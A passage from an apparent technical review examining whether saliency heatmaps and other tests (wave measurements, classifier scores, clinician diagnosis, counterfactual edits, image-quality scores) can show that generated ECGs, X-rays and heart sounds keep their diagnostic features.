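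The choice of network can matter as much as the quality of the images. *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* studied the diagnosis of drowning after death and compared saliency maps with areas that four people had marked on CT scans. The median intersection over union was 0.48 for one network, 0.34 for another and 0.14 for a third. The third network's maps covered everything the people had marked, but only 14% of the highlighted area was inside the marks. Someone who checked only whether the marked area was highlighted would have rated this network highest.

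Experts may also fail to notice that an image has changed. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, altered X-rays so subtly that two radiologists identified the altered ones less than 45% of the time in a test with 270 pairs. In a commercial vendor's prototype, such alterations reduced the AUROC by 8.6% without affecting the heatmaps. Zhang and colleagues designed the alterations to expose weaknesses, so an ordinary generator may not cause the same problem. But their result shows that a doctor's inspection or a matching heatmap can't rule out a change that affects the diagnosis.

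If the heatmap for a generated X-ray misses the area where a radiologist would expect the disease, the network or the saliency method may be at fault, as with a real X-ray, or the generator may have failed to draw the disease there. Researchers can estimate how often the network or the saliency method is at fault by comparing heatmaps with outlines on real X-rays. Only a larger disagreement on generated X-rays would be evidence that the generator is at fault.

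### What two physicians learned from ECG heatmaps

In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) asked physicians to interpret Grad-CAM heatmaps from a network that predicts a person's sex from an ECG. Physicians cannot make this prediction themselves, so the researchers hoped the heatmaps would show which features differ between men and women. They built the network from part of an existing ECG generator and trained it on 5,000 recordings. It predicted sex correctly for 74% of the test recordings.

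Two physicians looked at the heatmaps, including 15 that the researchers had chosen because the network was most certain about them. Neither could find a waveform feature that consistently matched the warm areas. They had expected the heatmaps to highlight the same part of every QRS complex, but most did not. They trusted the network less after seeing the heatmaps and asked for its predicted probabilities and for information about the patients in the dataset.

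Storås and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps are not useful in the clinic, and they blame the saliency method more than the network. But the network was wrong about a quarter of the test recordings, so the physicians may have been right to trust it less. The study included only two physicians, with backgrounds in general medicine, diabetes and endocrinology, and cardiologists might have noticed more. A meaningful heatmap is also hard to recognise when nobody knows what the correct one would look like, as with PPGFlowECG's heatmaps for atherosclerosis.

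One of their observations suggests that two heatmaps could match simply because both are nearly blank. Among correctly classified recordings, 93% of the heatmaps for women were mostly dark blue, meaning that almost nothing stood out, compared with 60% of those for men. The physicians suspected that the network had learned the patterns of men's ECGs and classified any ECG without them as a woman's. If a generator's ECGs produced dark heatmaps equally often, a randomly chosen real and generated ECG from women would both have dark heatmaps 87% of the time, and this apparent match would show almost nothing about either waveform.

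Doctors' approval of a heatmap is not strong evidence that a generated signal keeps its diagnostic features. Arun and colleagues cite one study in which eye specialists rated Guided Backpropagation highly, although it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, and another in which saliency maps improved clinicians' readings no more than the network's prediction alone did.

### Where radiologists look on generated X-rays

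Eye tracking maps a person's attention, which researchers can then compare between real and generated images. In *Eyes Tell the Truth*, Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to test RoentGen, a generator that turns written radiology reports into chest X-rays. One radiologist first removed generated images with obvious faults. The researchers then showed 16 other radiologists 30 of the remaining images mixed with 30 real X-rays.

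The radiologists first diagnosed each X-ray without knowing that some were generated. About ten days later, they looked at the images again and judged whether each was real. The researchers call this method GazeVal.

| Measure | Real X-rays | Generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis agreed with the written report | 55% | 59% |
| Correctly judged to be real or generated | 86% | 74% |
| Share of the image viewed during diagnosis | 86% | 87% |
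| Share of the image viewed when judging realism | 76% | 76% |
| Time per image during diagnosis | 28.2 s | 30.3 s |
| Time per image when judging realism | 8.4 s | 8.7 s |

The radiologists' diagnoses are the best evidence in this study that RoentGen kept signs of disease. They agreed with the report about as often for generated X-rays as for real ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. But a diagnosis apparently needed to include only one of the report's findings to count as agreeing, so a generated X-ray could have lost some findings and still counted as a success.

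According to the abstract, the radiologists identified 96.6% of the generated images as fake, which makes the generator look much worse than their individual results do. On average, each radiologist recognised only 74% of the generated images. The abstract's figure seems to come from a vote among all 16, which was right for 96.7% of the real and generated images combined.

Wong and colleagues also conclude that X-rays with disease are harder to generate convincingly. The radiologists recognised 87.5% of generated X-rays with fluid around the lungs but only 75.0% of those with pneumonia, compared with 75.4% of those without disease. With 16 radiologists, these percentages would fit 16 images without disease and just one for each disease, so a peculiarity of a single image could explain the difference.

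The radiologists' gaze covered almost exactly the same share of the image in real and generated X-rays, even though they correctly told most of them apart. Similar attention did not mean the images had similar content, and matching heatmaps have the same problem. The share of the image viewed is a crude measure, though, because two people can each view 76% of an image and concentrate on different parts.

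The researchers therefore also compared where the radiologists' eyes rested. In the diagnosis task, the locations of the first fixations on real and generated images had a correlation of 0.47, but those of the longest fixations had a correlation of only 0.17. The researchers suggest that radiologists examine generated images differently once they look closely. But the longest fixations also depend on where the disease is in each X-ray. To find out how much of the difference is due to the generator, the researchers could have split the real X-rays into two groups and compared the fixations between them.

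The same team reports more measurements in *Shifts in Doctors' Eye Movements Between Real and AI-Generated Medical Images* (2025). Some of its figures are identical to those in *Eyes Tell the Truth*, so the two papers seem to describe the same recordings and do not count as independent evidence. The longest fixation lasted 576 milliseconds on average for generated X-rays and 559 for real ones. The researchers interpret this difference as increased scrutiny of the generated images. But the durations varied so much that chance alone could easily produce a 17-millisecond difference with 480 viewings of each kind.

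Human gaze can still reveal faults that a diagnostic classifier's heatmap would miss, such as a rib with an impossible shape, because radiologists look at almost the whole image. Wong and colleagues found that bones, medical devices, and fine details of the lungs and blood vessels were the hardest parts to generate. Researchers can also ask a radiologist what looked wrong.

A radiologist can look at an area without using it for the diagnosis, so a gaze map does not record the radiologist's reasons. Where radiologists look also depends on the task. When the same radiologists judged realism instead of making a diagnosis, the overlap between the areas they viewed was 73%. A classifier's heatmap likewise depends on the diagnosis being explained, so matching heatmaps for one disease do not show that the signs of another have survived.

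### Whether a heatmap can justify a decision

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. In their example, even if a pneumonia heatmap highlights the diseased part of the lung, doctors cannot tell whether the network responded to the cloudy tissue, the outline of the heart, or a texture left by the X-ray machine. Doctors tend to assume that the network used the same feature they would have used.

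They instead recommend thorough testing on data from the same hospital and from others, and they advise against requiring explanations for medical AI. In their view, if a network has proved accurate and safe in such tests, doctors can use it without a convincing explanation of each prediction. They accept explanations for other purposes, such as finding faults in a system.

The main difficulty with relying on validation is that the test data may contain the same shortcuts as the training data. Heatmaps can help by suggesting what to test next. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, noticed that heatmaps highlighted letters on COVID-19 X-rays and suspected the model was using them. They confirmed this by swapping the letters, but that experiment was also a form of validation.

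Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, took a more radical position in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that was right everywhere would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. She wrote that a saliency map can show which parts of an image a network ignores, but not how it uses the rest. In her example, the maps for a photograph of a dog look almost the same for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

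Rudin prefers models that people can understand directly, and she disputes the common belief that these must be less accurate. For images, she describes networks that compare parts of a new picture with examples from the training data and show the user both. For ECGs, a simple model could add up points for measurements such as the width of the QRS complex.

Simple models built on ECG measurements work best when doctors already know which measurements matter. Jia, Zhu and Lv (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, note that such models are interpretable and can work well with little data, but that noise in children's ECGs can cause measurement errors. Deep networks often do better than these models on carefully prepared datasets. A simple model to predict sex from an ECG would be hard to build, because doctors do not know which measurements to include.

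People who defend heatmaps mostly defend them for more limited purposes. Developers use them to find faults, and researchers use them to form hypotheses or to summarise what a network does across many patients. Wagner and colleagues, for example, averaged heatmaps over many ECGs to find which parts of the heartbeat their networks used for each diagnosis. The Stanford researchers think saliency methods have helped people develop and understand models but are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

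Using heatmaps to form hypotheses is reasonable only if someone then tests the hypotheses. In an earlier study, some of Storås's co-authors had used Grad-CAM to explain how a network predicts sex from ECGs, and the heatmaps highlighted the falling part of the R wave. Storås and colleagues used Grad-CAM with a different network, and the heatmaps did not consistently highlight that part. Changing the slope of the R wave in real ECGs and checking whether the predictions changed would have been a better test than a second set of heatmaps.

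More recent reviews still disagree. Jia and colleagues warn that slight noise or movement can shift an ECG heatmap considerably without changing the prediction. They also worry that an appealing picture may persuade doctors to accept a wrong answer. *Evaluating Explainability* (2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is more optimistic, arguing that explanations let doctors compare a system's reasoning with their own judgement, provided they first pass a series of tests.

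### Four criteria for medical devices

The FDA researchers propose four criteria for explanations in medical imaging devices.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar images have similar explanations | Rotate the image or vary the X-ray dose |
| Plausibility | The explanation agrees with expert knowledge | Measure the overlap with a known lesion |
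| Fidelity | The explanation reflects how the model works | Randomise the weights or delete the highlighted area |
| Usefulness | The explanation helps doctors with their task | Compare doctors' work with and without it |

They recommend testing the criteria in this order, so that only explanations that pass the first three go on to a study with doctors. They do not set a minimum score, because they think it should depend on the device and its purpose.

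To demonstrate the first three criteria, they used 150 computer-simulated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. They tested Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, two methods related to Grad-CAM, on a network that detects lesions. The heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers varied the X-ray dose or rotated the image, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. If the heatmaps for a generated X-ray differed from those for a real one by a similar amount, the cause could be a harmless difference in brightness or noise.

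But consistency isn't enough for checking a generator. A heatmap that never changes is perfectly consistent, but it wouldn't show that a lesion had disappeared. The simulated mammograms are useful here because the researchers can produce the same breast with and without a lesion. A suitable saliency method should give similar heatmaps after a small change in dose and clearly different ones after the lesion is removed.

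The proposed order could also lead people to discard useful heatmaps. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of an image. A heatmap that highlights this information is faithful but has low plausibility, so it could fail the second test before anyone measured its fidelity. That may be acceptable for a device used by doctors, but a developer would want to see the heatmap because it exposes a fault in the classifier. The FDA researchers acknowledge that developers and doctors need different things from explanations, and designed their criteria for doctors.

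The paper does not represent FDA policy. In 2024, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. These encourage manufacturers to explain a device's logic where possible, but they set no standard for heatmaps. Jia and colleagues write that regulators increasingly want evidence that explanations are reproducible and improve doctors' accuracy, but they cite no specific requirement. Such a requirement for devices would still not establish that heatmaps are a valid way to check generated data.

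### Which position supports checking a generator with heatmaps?

Ghassemi and colleagues object mainly to using explanations for decisions about individual patients, whereas researchers who check a generator are assessing its output as a whole. That is more like an audit, for which Ghassemi and colleagues consider explanations more suitable. But their point that a heatmap shows which part of the input mattered, and not why, still applies. Their preference for validation would lead researchers to test the signs of disease in the generated signals directly.

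Rudin's approach would change the classifier instead. If a model diagnosed first-degree atrioventricular block from the PR interval, it might output an interval of 220 milliseconds for a real ECG and 170 milliseconds for its generated counterpart. Anyone could then see without a heatmap that the generator had lost the diagnostic sign.

The strongest support for heatmaps comes from people who use them to find faults, which is different from using them as validation. A developer who sees heat on an artefact investigates the generator, and Slootweg and colleagues' retinal scans show that this may be worthwhile. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer loses a little time. Researchers who use a matching heatmap as validation treat the absence of a visible fault as a reason to stop looking, which is justified only if the heatmaps would probably have revealed a fault.

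Researchers could test whether heatmaps meet the FDA researchers' usefulness criterion by giving doctors pairs of real and generated ECGs and asking which generated ECGs had lost a diagnostic feature. Some of the generated ECGs would come from a working generator and some from one that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Half of the doctors would see only the ECGs, and the other half would also see the heatmaps. If the heatmaps did not help doctors find more of the damaged ECGs, or if they made doctors more willing to accept damaged ECGs, researchers would have good reason to leave heatmaps out of the validation.

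## Tests that measure directly whether diagnostic features survive

Researchers can check whether a generated ECG kept a raised ST segment by measuring the segment. They can also use a classifier or have a cardiologist diagnose the generated ECG, then compare that diagnosis with the one for the real recording. Each test has gaps, but each can produce clear evidence against the generator, which published heatmap comparisons have rarely produced.

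### Measuring the waves

When a generator converts one recording into another, researchers can measure the real and generated signals with the same software and compare the results patient by patient. In *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads*, Presacan, Dorobanţiu and colleagues (2025) tested a generator that produces the missing leads of an ECG from lead I. They used 9,514 normal ECGs, keeping 952 for testing, and measured the signals with a commercial ECG program.

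The generated ECGs looked natural. In the table, R² ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation between patients that the real and generated measurements have in common. Standard deviations follow the means.

| Measurement | Real ECGs | Generated ECGs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between beats | 886 ± 161 ms | 887 ± 164 ms | 0.97 |
| QT interval (start of the QRS complex to end of the T wave) | 397 ± 30 ms | 399 ± 31 ms | 0.91 |
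| PR interval | 160 ± 23 ms | 160 ± 20 ms | 0.66 |
| Width of the QRS complex | 91 ± 9 ms | 90 ± 7 ms | 0.20 |
| Height of the ST segment in lead V3 | 0.073 ± 0.066 mV | 0.072 ± 0.036 mV | 0.49 |
| Height of the R wave in lead V3 | 0.856 ± 0.477 mV | 0.726 ± 0.132 mV | 0.05 |

The generator reproduced beat timing well because all leads record the same beats. It could hardly predict the R wave in V3, a chest lead almost at right angles to lead I, so it produced a wave of roughly average height for everyone. Presacan and colleagues warn that a patient with a heart attack in a region that lead I does not record would get normal ST segments in the generated leads. They did not test this, since all their ECGs were normal.

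The mean ST height is almost the same in the real and generated ECGs, but the generated heights vary only about half as much, a difference that comparing averages alone would miss. For QRS width, 90% of the errors were between −16 and +14 milliseconds, but normal QRS complexes differ so little that a program that drew a 91-millisecond complex for everyone would do about as well. Testing whether a generator preserves wide complexes therefore requires patients who have them.

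Presacan and colleagues also plotted each error against the true height of the wave. In V3, the true height accounted for 92% of the variation in the errors, because the generator made tall R waves too short and short ones too tall. They treat this as separate evidence that the generator guesses the average, but the 92% follows almost entirely from the low R² and the narrow spread in the table. Any generator that makes a sensible guess from incomplete information will make errors of this kind.

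*MD-ViSCo* (2025) converts between several kinds of vital-sign waveforms. Because abnormal cases are scarce, it reports errors separately for patients inside and outside the normal range. It omits P-wave measurements because its signals have only 125 samples per second, so it does not check one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation.

These tests also need to account for the measurement software's own errors. *Cross-Learning Between ECG and PCG* (2025) reconstructed ECGs from the heart sounds of people who were not in the training data. The average error in the QT interval was 38.8 milliseconds, but the software's error on the original ECGs was already 17.6 milliseconds, so only the difference can be attributed to the generator. *LVCG* (2026) reports a QT error of about 92 milliseconds for ECGs reconstructed from three leads. According to Presacan and colleagues, US regulators consider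 a QT change of 10 milliseconds clinically significant, so an error of 92 milliseconds would be disqualifying if it came from the generator. Measuring the software's error on real ECGs would show how much of the 92 milliseconds came from the generator.

Signals generated from a label have no matching real signal, so researchers can only compare groups of generated signals with groups of real ones. One option is to compare the correlations between ECG leads. *High-Fidelity Synthetic ECG Generation via Mel-Spectrogram Informed Diffusion Training* reports that a new training method reduced the average error in these correlations from 0.140 to 0.042. This is a useful check on realism, but a generator could get every correlation right and still produce a healthy ECG when given a disease label.

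All these measurements require someone to list the relevant features beforehand. That is possible for a conduction block, which doctors define by intervals, but not for a condition like atherosclerosis, which has no accepted sign on the ECG.

### Comparing a classifier's scores

A classifier can detect features that nobody has listed. Lomoio, Veltri and Guzzi (*BiMa-ECGSR*, 2026) trained a classifier on real 12-lead ECGs, then ran it unchanged on real ECGs and on ECGs that their generator had completed from fewer leads. The average AUROC over five diagnostic groups was 0.912 for real ECGs, 0.908 for ECGs completed from four leads, and 0.843 for ECGs completed from lead II alone.

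The leads generated from lead II closely matched the real ones in shape, with a median correlation of 0.914, but still lost considerable diagnostic information. The scores may not reflect all of this loss, because Lomoio and colleagues rescaled every lead to the same standard deviation. Their tests therefore could not detect a generator that made all the waves in a lead too small.

AUROC also describes a group, so it can stay the same even if individual patients' results change. Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives two patients with a disease scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people 0.5 and 0.1. The AUROC is 0.75, because the patient has the higher score in three of the four pairs of one patient and one healthy person. If the two patients' scores are swapped on the generated ECGs, the AUROC is still 0.75, although each patient's score has changed by 0.5.

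For paired signals, researchers should compare each patient's two scores and report how often the diagnosis changes. Some diagnoses would change even without a generator, so researchers also need to measure how often the diagnosis changes between two stretches of the same real recording.

Other controls measure how much a generator contributes. Chacun, Akeddar and colleagues, in *Generative Reconstruction of Reduced-Lead ECG for Arrhythmia Classification*, replaced three of the twelve leads with generated ones and ran a classifier for 27 diagnoses. On the metric of the PhysioNet Challenge, a public competition, the classifier scored 0.476 with all the real leads, 0.424 with leads from a diffusion model and 0.397 with leads from a generative adversarial network (GAN). It scored 0.307 when the three leads were filled with zeros. The diffusion model recovered about 69% of the score lost by zeroing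 the leads, and the GAN about 53%.

Calculating these percentages requires the scores for the real and empty leads. The AUROCs of the two generators, 0.947 and 0.942, barely differ. Zeros are an easy control to beat, because a classifier trained on complete ECGs has not been trained on flat leads. Leads copied from an average patient would be a harder test.

A stable score still doesn't prove that the signs of disease survived, because the scores and heatmaps for each pair will also agree if the classifier relies on a shortcut that the generator copied.

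### Training on generated data and testing on real data

Another approach is to train a classifier only on generated data and test it on real patients. It can recognise their disease only if it learned something useful from the generated data. *Is synthetic data generation effective in maintaining clinical biomarkers?* (Hosseini and Serag, 2025) applied this test to three types of images generated by a diffusion model and compared each classifier with one trained on real images.

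| Images | AUROC, trained on real | AUROC, trained on generated | Accuracy, trained on real | Accuracy, trained on generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 96% | 95% |
| Retinal scans (three diseases and normal) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 99% | 96% |
| Breast tissue under the microscope (cancer) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 83% | 82% |

Hosseini and Serag conclude that the generated images preserve important biomarkers. The results do show that the images contain enough information to train a good classifier. But for retinal scans, training on generated instead of real images raised the error rate from 1% to 4%, or from about 10 mistakes to 39 on the 968 test scans, even though the AUROC was the same to two decimal places. The generated training set was only a tenth the size of the real one, which may explain part of the difference.

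They describe all the differences as statistically non-significant. That doesn't show that the classifiers are equally good, especially as the p-value for chest X-rays was 0.07. To show equivalence, they would have had to decide beforehand how large a loss was acceptable and then rule out a larger one.

This test protects against patterns that exist only in generated data, such as the faint code that Chu and colleagues found in translated maps. A classifier may learn such a pattern but cannot use it on real patients. *Synthetic ECG Generation for Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning in Arrhythmia Classification* (2024) reports that a classifier trained on ECGs from one of its generators scored 0.91 on other generated ECGs but only 0.67 on real ones.

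The score also depends on how researchers choose the generated training set. In *Empirical-Distribution Matching for Synthetic ECG Classification*, Kolbeinsson and Kolbeinsson drew training sets from the same ECG generator in thirteen ways. None gave a better AUROC on real ECGs than matching the mix of patients in the original data. Some alternatives distorted the proportions of the diagnoses, and others reduced the variety within a diagnosis or broke the link between diagnosis and demographics. A low score may therefore result from the sampling rather than the generator.

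A classifier trained on generated signals can score well on real ones even if the generator has lost a diagnostic sign, as long as another sign is enough for the diagnosis. For example, a generator could wrongly put P waves in every ECG with atrial fibrillation, and a classifier trained on these ECGs could still recognise real cases by their irregular rhythm. The real test data should also come from a different hospital than the generator's training data, so that any shortcut the generator copied is less likely to raise the score.

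### Checking labels with a fixed classifier

Many generators receive a label, such as "abnormal", and produce a signal to match. Researchers can test these signals with a classifier trained on real data and measure how often its output matches the label. Bao, Bi and colleagues (2026) did this with four-second heart sound clips in *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*. They trained the classifier on real clips, then tested it on 2,475 other real clips and 1,000 generated ones.

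| Requested or true label | Real clips recognised | Generated clips recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| Abnormal | 87.4% | 70.4% |

The classifier judged 148 of the 500 "abnormal" generated clips to be normal. At its error rate on real clips, it would have misjudged about 63. The generator seems to have lost the abnormality in many clips. Its normal clips were slightly easier to recognise than real ones.

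Overall accuracy was 92.2% on real clips and 82.8% on generated ones, but these figures are hard to compare because 78% of the real clips were normal and only half of the generated ones were. With equal numbers of normal and abnormal clips, accuracy on the real ones would have been 90.5%. The drop in accuracy was entirely in the abnormal clips, which can't be seen from overall accuracy, so researchers should report each class separately.

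Bao and colleagues point out that their labels apply to whole recordings, so a four-second clip labelled abnormal may contain nothing abnormal. But the real test clips had the same problem, so it probably does not explain the difference.

Bao and colleagues also measured how plausible the clips were as heart sounds. The generated clips had a weaker rhythm and more sudden bursts of sound, though their heartbeats were about the right length. They warn that keeping only the most plausible clips could remove the abnormal ones. A murmur is faint and irregular, so a filter for clean, regular sound may discard it.

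Agreement with the label does not show whether the generated signals vary, because a generator can achieve it by repeating one exaggerated example of each disease. Training a new classifier on the generated signals and testing it on real patients would be more likely to expose a lack of variety.

### Diagnosis by clinicians

Clinicians can look for signs that no classifier has learned. In a fair test, they diagnose signals without knowing which are real, as cardiologists did when they looked for atrial fibrillation in PPGFlowECG's output. In Mahmood's *From Generation to Clinical Validation*, nine clinicians sorted 186 real and generated ECGs into normal rhythms and arrhythmias. Their average accuracy was 73.7% for real ECGs and 74.1% for generated ones.

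The clinicians recognised 91.3% of the real normal rhythms and 94.7% of the generated ones. Given their overall accuracy, they must have done much worse on the arrhythmias. If half of the ECGs had an arrhythmia, they recognised only about 56% of the real ones and 54% of the generated ones, which is little better than guessing. In that case, the similar results for real and generated ECGs are weak evidence that the diagnostic features survived, because the clinicians might have done no worse if the generator had lost some of them. The task also did not require them to judge intervals or ST segments.

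Bao and colleagues' listening test had a more extreme form of this problem. Two cardiologists listened to 40 real and 20 generated clips. They recognised 25% and 15% of the real abnormal clips, and 20% and 10% of the generated ones. The results for real and generated clips are similar, but a generator that erased every murmur could have scored nearly as well. Bao and colleagues call the test a pilot and attribute the low scores partly to the shortness of the clips.

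A test with clinicians is therefore informative only if they can make the diagnosis from real signals. With paired signals, researchers could also show each clinician a patient's real and generated ECGs in sessions several weeks apart, and show some of the real ECGs twice. The repeats would show how often clinicians change their diagnosis when the ECG is the same.

### Changing one feature at a time

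None of these tests shows which feature a classifier used. Researchers can find out by changing one property of the signal and keeping the rest the same. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a review, describes raising the ST segment or lengthening the PR interval step by step while watching how the prediction changes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generative counterfactual framework for explainable artificial intelligence-ECG predictions*, use a generator to alter an ECG until a model's output rises or falls, then measure what changed in the waves. The changes were those a cardiologist would expect. When they pushed one model's output towards atrial fibrillation, the P waves gradually disappeared and the rhythm became more irregular. When they pushed another model's output towards high blood potassium, the T waves grew taller, the PR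 interval lengthened and the QRS complex widened.

They also tried the method on models for which the right answer was known. For example, when they altered ECGs to raise the output of a model that predicts P-wave height, the P waves became taller. Grad-CAM had difficulty with a similar task in Wagner and colleagues' tests.

However, a generator trained on real patients' ECGs tends to change features together if they usually occur together. The PR interval may have lengthened because the potassium model uses it, or because the generator's training data rarely included tall, peaked T waves without a long PR interval. Editing the signal by hand avoids this ambiguity but can produce ECGs that no heart would produce, and a classifier's response to those may mean little.

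Counterfactual edits test the classifier, so on their own they don't show that another generator's output kept a feature. They can help show this when researchers make the same edit to a real ECG and its generated counterpart. If lowering the ST segment by 0.1 millivolts sharply lowers the heart attack score for the real ECG but barely changes it for the generated one, the classifier must be responding to something else in the generated ECG, even if the original scores and heatmaps were identical.

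### Image-quality scores and blurred tumours

Papers about generated images often report general quality scores instead of these tests. One of the most common is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a network trained on everyday photographs to turn each image into a list of features. It then compares the averages and the spread of these features in the real and generated images. With a single feature, the formula would be

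FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for real and generated images, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations. Lower is better. The score compares two collections, so it cannot show whether any particular image has the right disease.

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested FID and many similar scores by damaging real brain scans in known ways. When they blurred the edges of tumours, almost none of the scores changed noticeably. A surgeon or radiotherapist needs to know exactly where those edges are. The strongest blur did reduce the estimated quality of the outlines drawn by a tumour-outlining program, from 0.948 to 0.845 on a scale from 0 to 1.

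Some kinds of damage improved FID, where lower is better. FID fell when Deo and colleagues replaced part of the test set with copies of training images, so a generator that memorises its training images could get an excellent score. It also fell when they removed everyone with the rarest of three arrangements of the brain's arteries. People generate medical data partly to obtain rare cases, so a score that can improve when those cases are missing is a poor guide.

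The scores also ranked generators misleadingly. For scans of blood vessels, a GAN had better scores than a variational autoencoder on several measures, but the estimated quality of its vessel outlines was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the autoencoder. Hosseini and Serag's results show that a poor FID does not necessarily mean that features were lost. Their breast tissue images had an FID of 107 to 110, compared with about 45 for their chest X-rays, but training on generated images lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 in both cases.

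The outlining test also missed some faults. Its quality estimate stayed between 0.90 and 0.91 when Deo and colleagues removed the rare arrangement or gave brain tissue an impossible contrast. Another network produced the estimates, which adds some uncertainty. For the blurred tumours, a direct comparison with the correct outlines, which were available, would have been more convincing. Deo and colleagues recommend combining tests of a medical task with carefully chosen quality scores, because each misses faults that the other can detect.

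### Two recent proposals

Gatoula, Dimas and Iakovidis (2025), in *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility*, propose a score that is similar to a heatmap comparison but is based on which kinds of features mattered, not where they were. They train a classifier made of four separate networks. Two receive colour information (green to red, and blue to yellow), one receives coarse light and dark shapes, and one receives fine texture. Each contributes a number between −1 and 1 to the diagnosis. The four numbers for a generated image form its profile, and the score is the cosine similarity between this profile and the average profile of real images.

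Gatoula and colleagues checked the score by training classifiers on high-scoring generated images and testing them on real ones. For one set of images from a swallowed camera, the AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.716 when the generated images were selected at random. Their headline relative improvement of 54.6% matches a case in which the AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.920, so the comparison classifier had learned very little. For one set of retinal photographs, selecting by score lowered the AUROC from 0.936 to 0.905.

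The score shares one of Grad-CAM's weaknesses, because cosine similarity compares only the proportions of the numbers, not their size. Suppose the average real profile is (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, −0.2) and a generated image has (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1). The similarity is 1, the maximum, although every feature contributes only half as much. Reporting the size of the contributions as well would reveal the loss.

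In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues at the FDA (2026) take a broader approach. Their software measures how closely the features of generated and real images agree, how much of the real variety the generated images cover, and how often the generated images break known rules. Its report on the dataset also covers missing patient information, differences between groups of patients and the quality of the documentation.

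The rule check is the most relevant to diagnostic features. Researchers list constraints, such as the shapes a cell nucleus can have, and the software calculates the share of generated images that violate at least one. In a demonstration on microscope images of tumours, 1% to 5% of generated images fell outside the range of the real images on individual features.

A general rule for ECGs, such as "the PR interval must be within the range found in real patients", would miss the most important faults. A generator could satisfy this rule even if it turned every case of atrial fibrillation into a normal rhythm. The rules would have to depend on the diagnosis, for example by requiring that an ECG labelled as a first-degree block have a PR interval above 200 milliseconds. Kahaki and colleagues deliberately set no pass mark, and they caution that their results do not establish clinical validity.

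### Turning a heatmap comparison into a test

A heatmap comparison could also become a proper test if researchers chose the classifier, layer and similarity score before looking at any results, used the whole test set and included controls. The score should use the maps before negative values are set to zero, with both signals on a common scale, so that weaker features and evidence against the diagnosis remain visible. Researchers should also align the heartbeats first, because a small delay could otherwise look like a lost feature.

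They then need a cut-off for what counts as a match. To choose one, they could take real ECGs from patients outside the test set and make harmless changes, such as adding a little noise. If they set the cut-off at the similarity that 90% of the pairs of original and altered ECGs reach, they would know how often the test passes a signal that has kept its features.

A correlation cut-off that suits heatmaps from one classifier may be far too strict for comparing heatmaps from two. *Signal or noise?*, an evaluation of saliency methods for ECGs, found an average correlation of only 0.52 between heatmaps from copies of the same ECG network trained from different random starting values. Requiring a correlation of 0.8 between two classifiers' heatmaps would therefore usually reject even a perfect generator.

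The controls show how often heatmaps match for reasons that have nothing to do with the generator's quality.

| Control | What to compare | What it would mean if these heatmaps matched as often as the generator's |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis | Real ECGs from two patients with the same disease | The match reflects what such patients have in common |
| Another diagnosis | Real ECGs from patients with different diseases | The heatmaps do not distinguish the diseases |
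| Shuffled inputs | A patient's real ECG and one generated from another patient's pulse | The match does not depend on the patient's own pulse |
| Failed generator | Real ECGs and output on which the classifier does no better than chance | Heatmaps match even when the diagnostic information is gone |
| Erased feature | A real ECG before and after removing the sign of disease | The heatmaps cannot detect the loss of that sign |
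| Untrained classifier | Real and generated ECGs, using a network with random weights | The match comes from the signals' general shape and the network's design |

An ECG generated from a label does not represent any particular patient, so it would be a good result if it matched a real ECG with the same diagnosis as closely as two real patients' ECGs match each other. An ECG translated from a patient's own pulse should match that patient's real ECG more closely than this.

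Several of these controls would take little work. Fang and colleagues already had a failed generator, the plain rectified flow, whose average AUROC was 0.499, and they could have shuffled the pulses in their test set with a few lines of code. Random maps of equal resolution, which Karimov and colleagues used to test Grad-CAM, would help estimate how often coarse maps match by chance.

The most important control is a signal with a diagnostic feature erased, because it reproduces the fault that researchers want to rule out. They should repeat this control for each diagnostic sign, for example by removing P waves from normal ECGs and flattening raised ST segments, because the heatmaps may show one loss but not the other.

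### How much a match should count

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the heatmaps match in 90% of cases where the generated ECG kept the diagnostic feature, and in 80% of cases where it lost the feature. Someone who initially considers the two possibilities equally likely can update this after a match with Bayes' rule:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

The match has raised the probability that the feature survived from 50% to only 53%. If the controls instead show that heatmaps match in 20% of cases where the feature is gone, the same calculation gives 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. The two heatmaps might look exactly the same in both situations, so a reader needs the control results to judge how strong the evidence is.

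A large test set cannot fully make up for a poor test. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 pairs to estimate *p*, the share of ECGs that kept the feature. If heatmaps match in 90% of the preserved cases and 80% of the others, the overall share of matches is 0.9*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*). If 83% of the heatmaps matched, the estimate of *p* would be only 30%. The margin of error would be about 23 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 53%.

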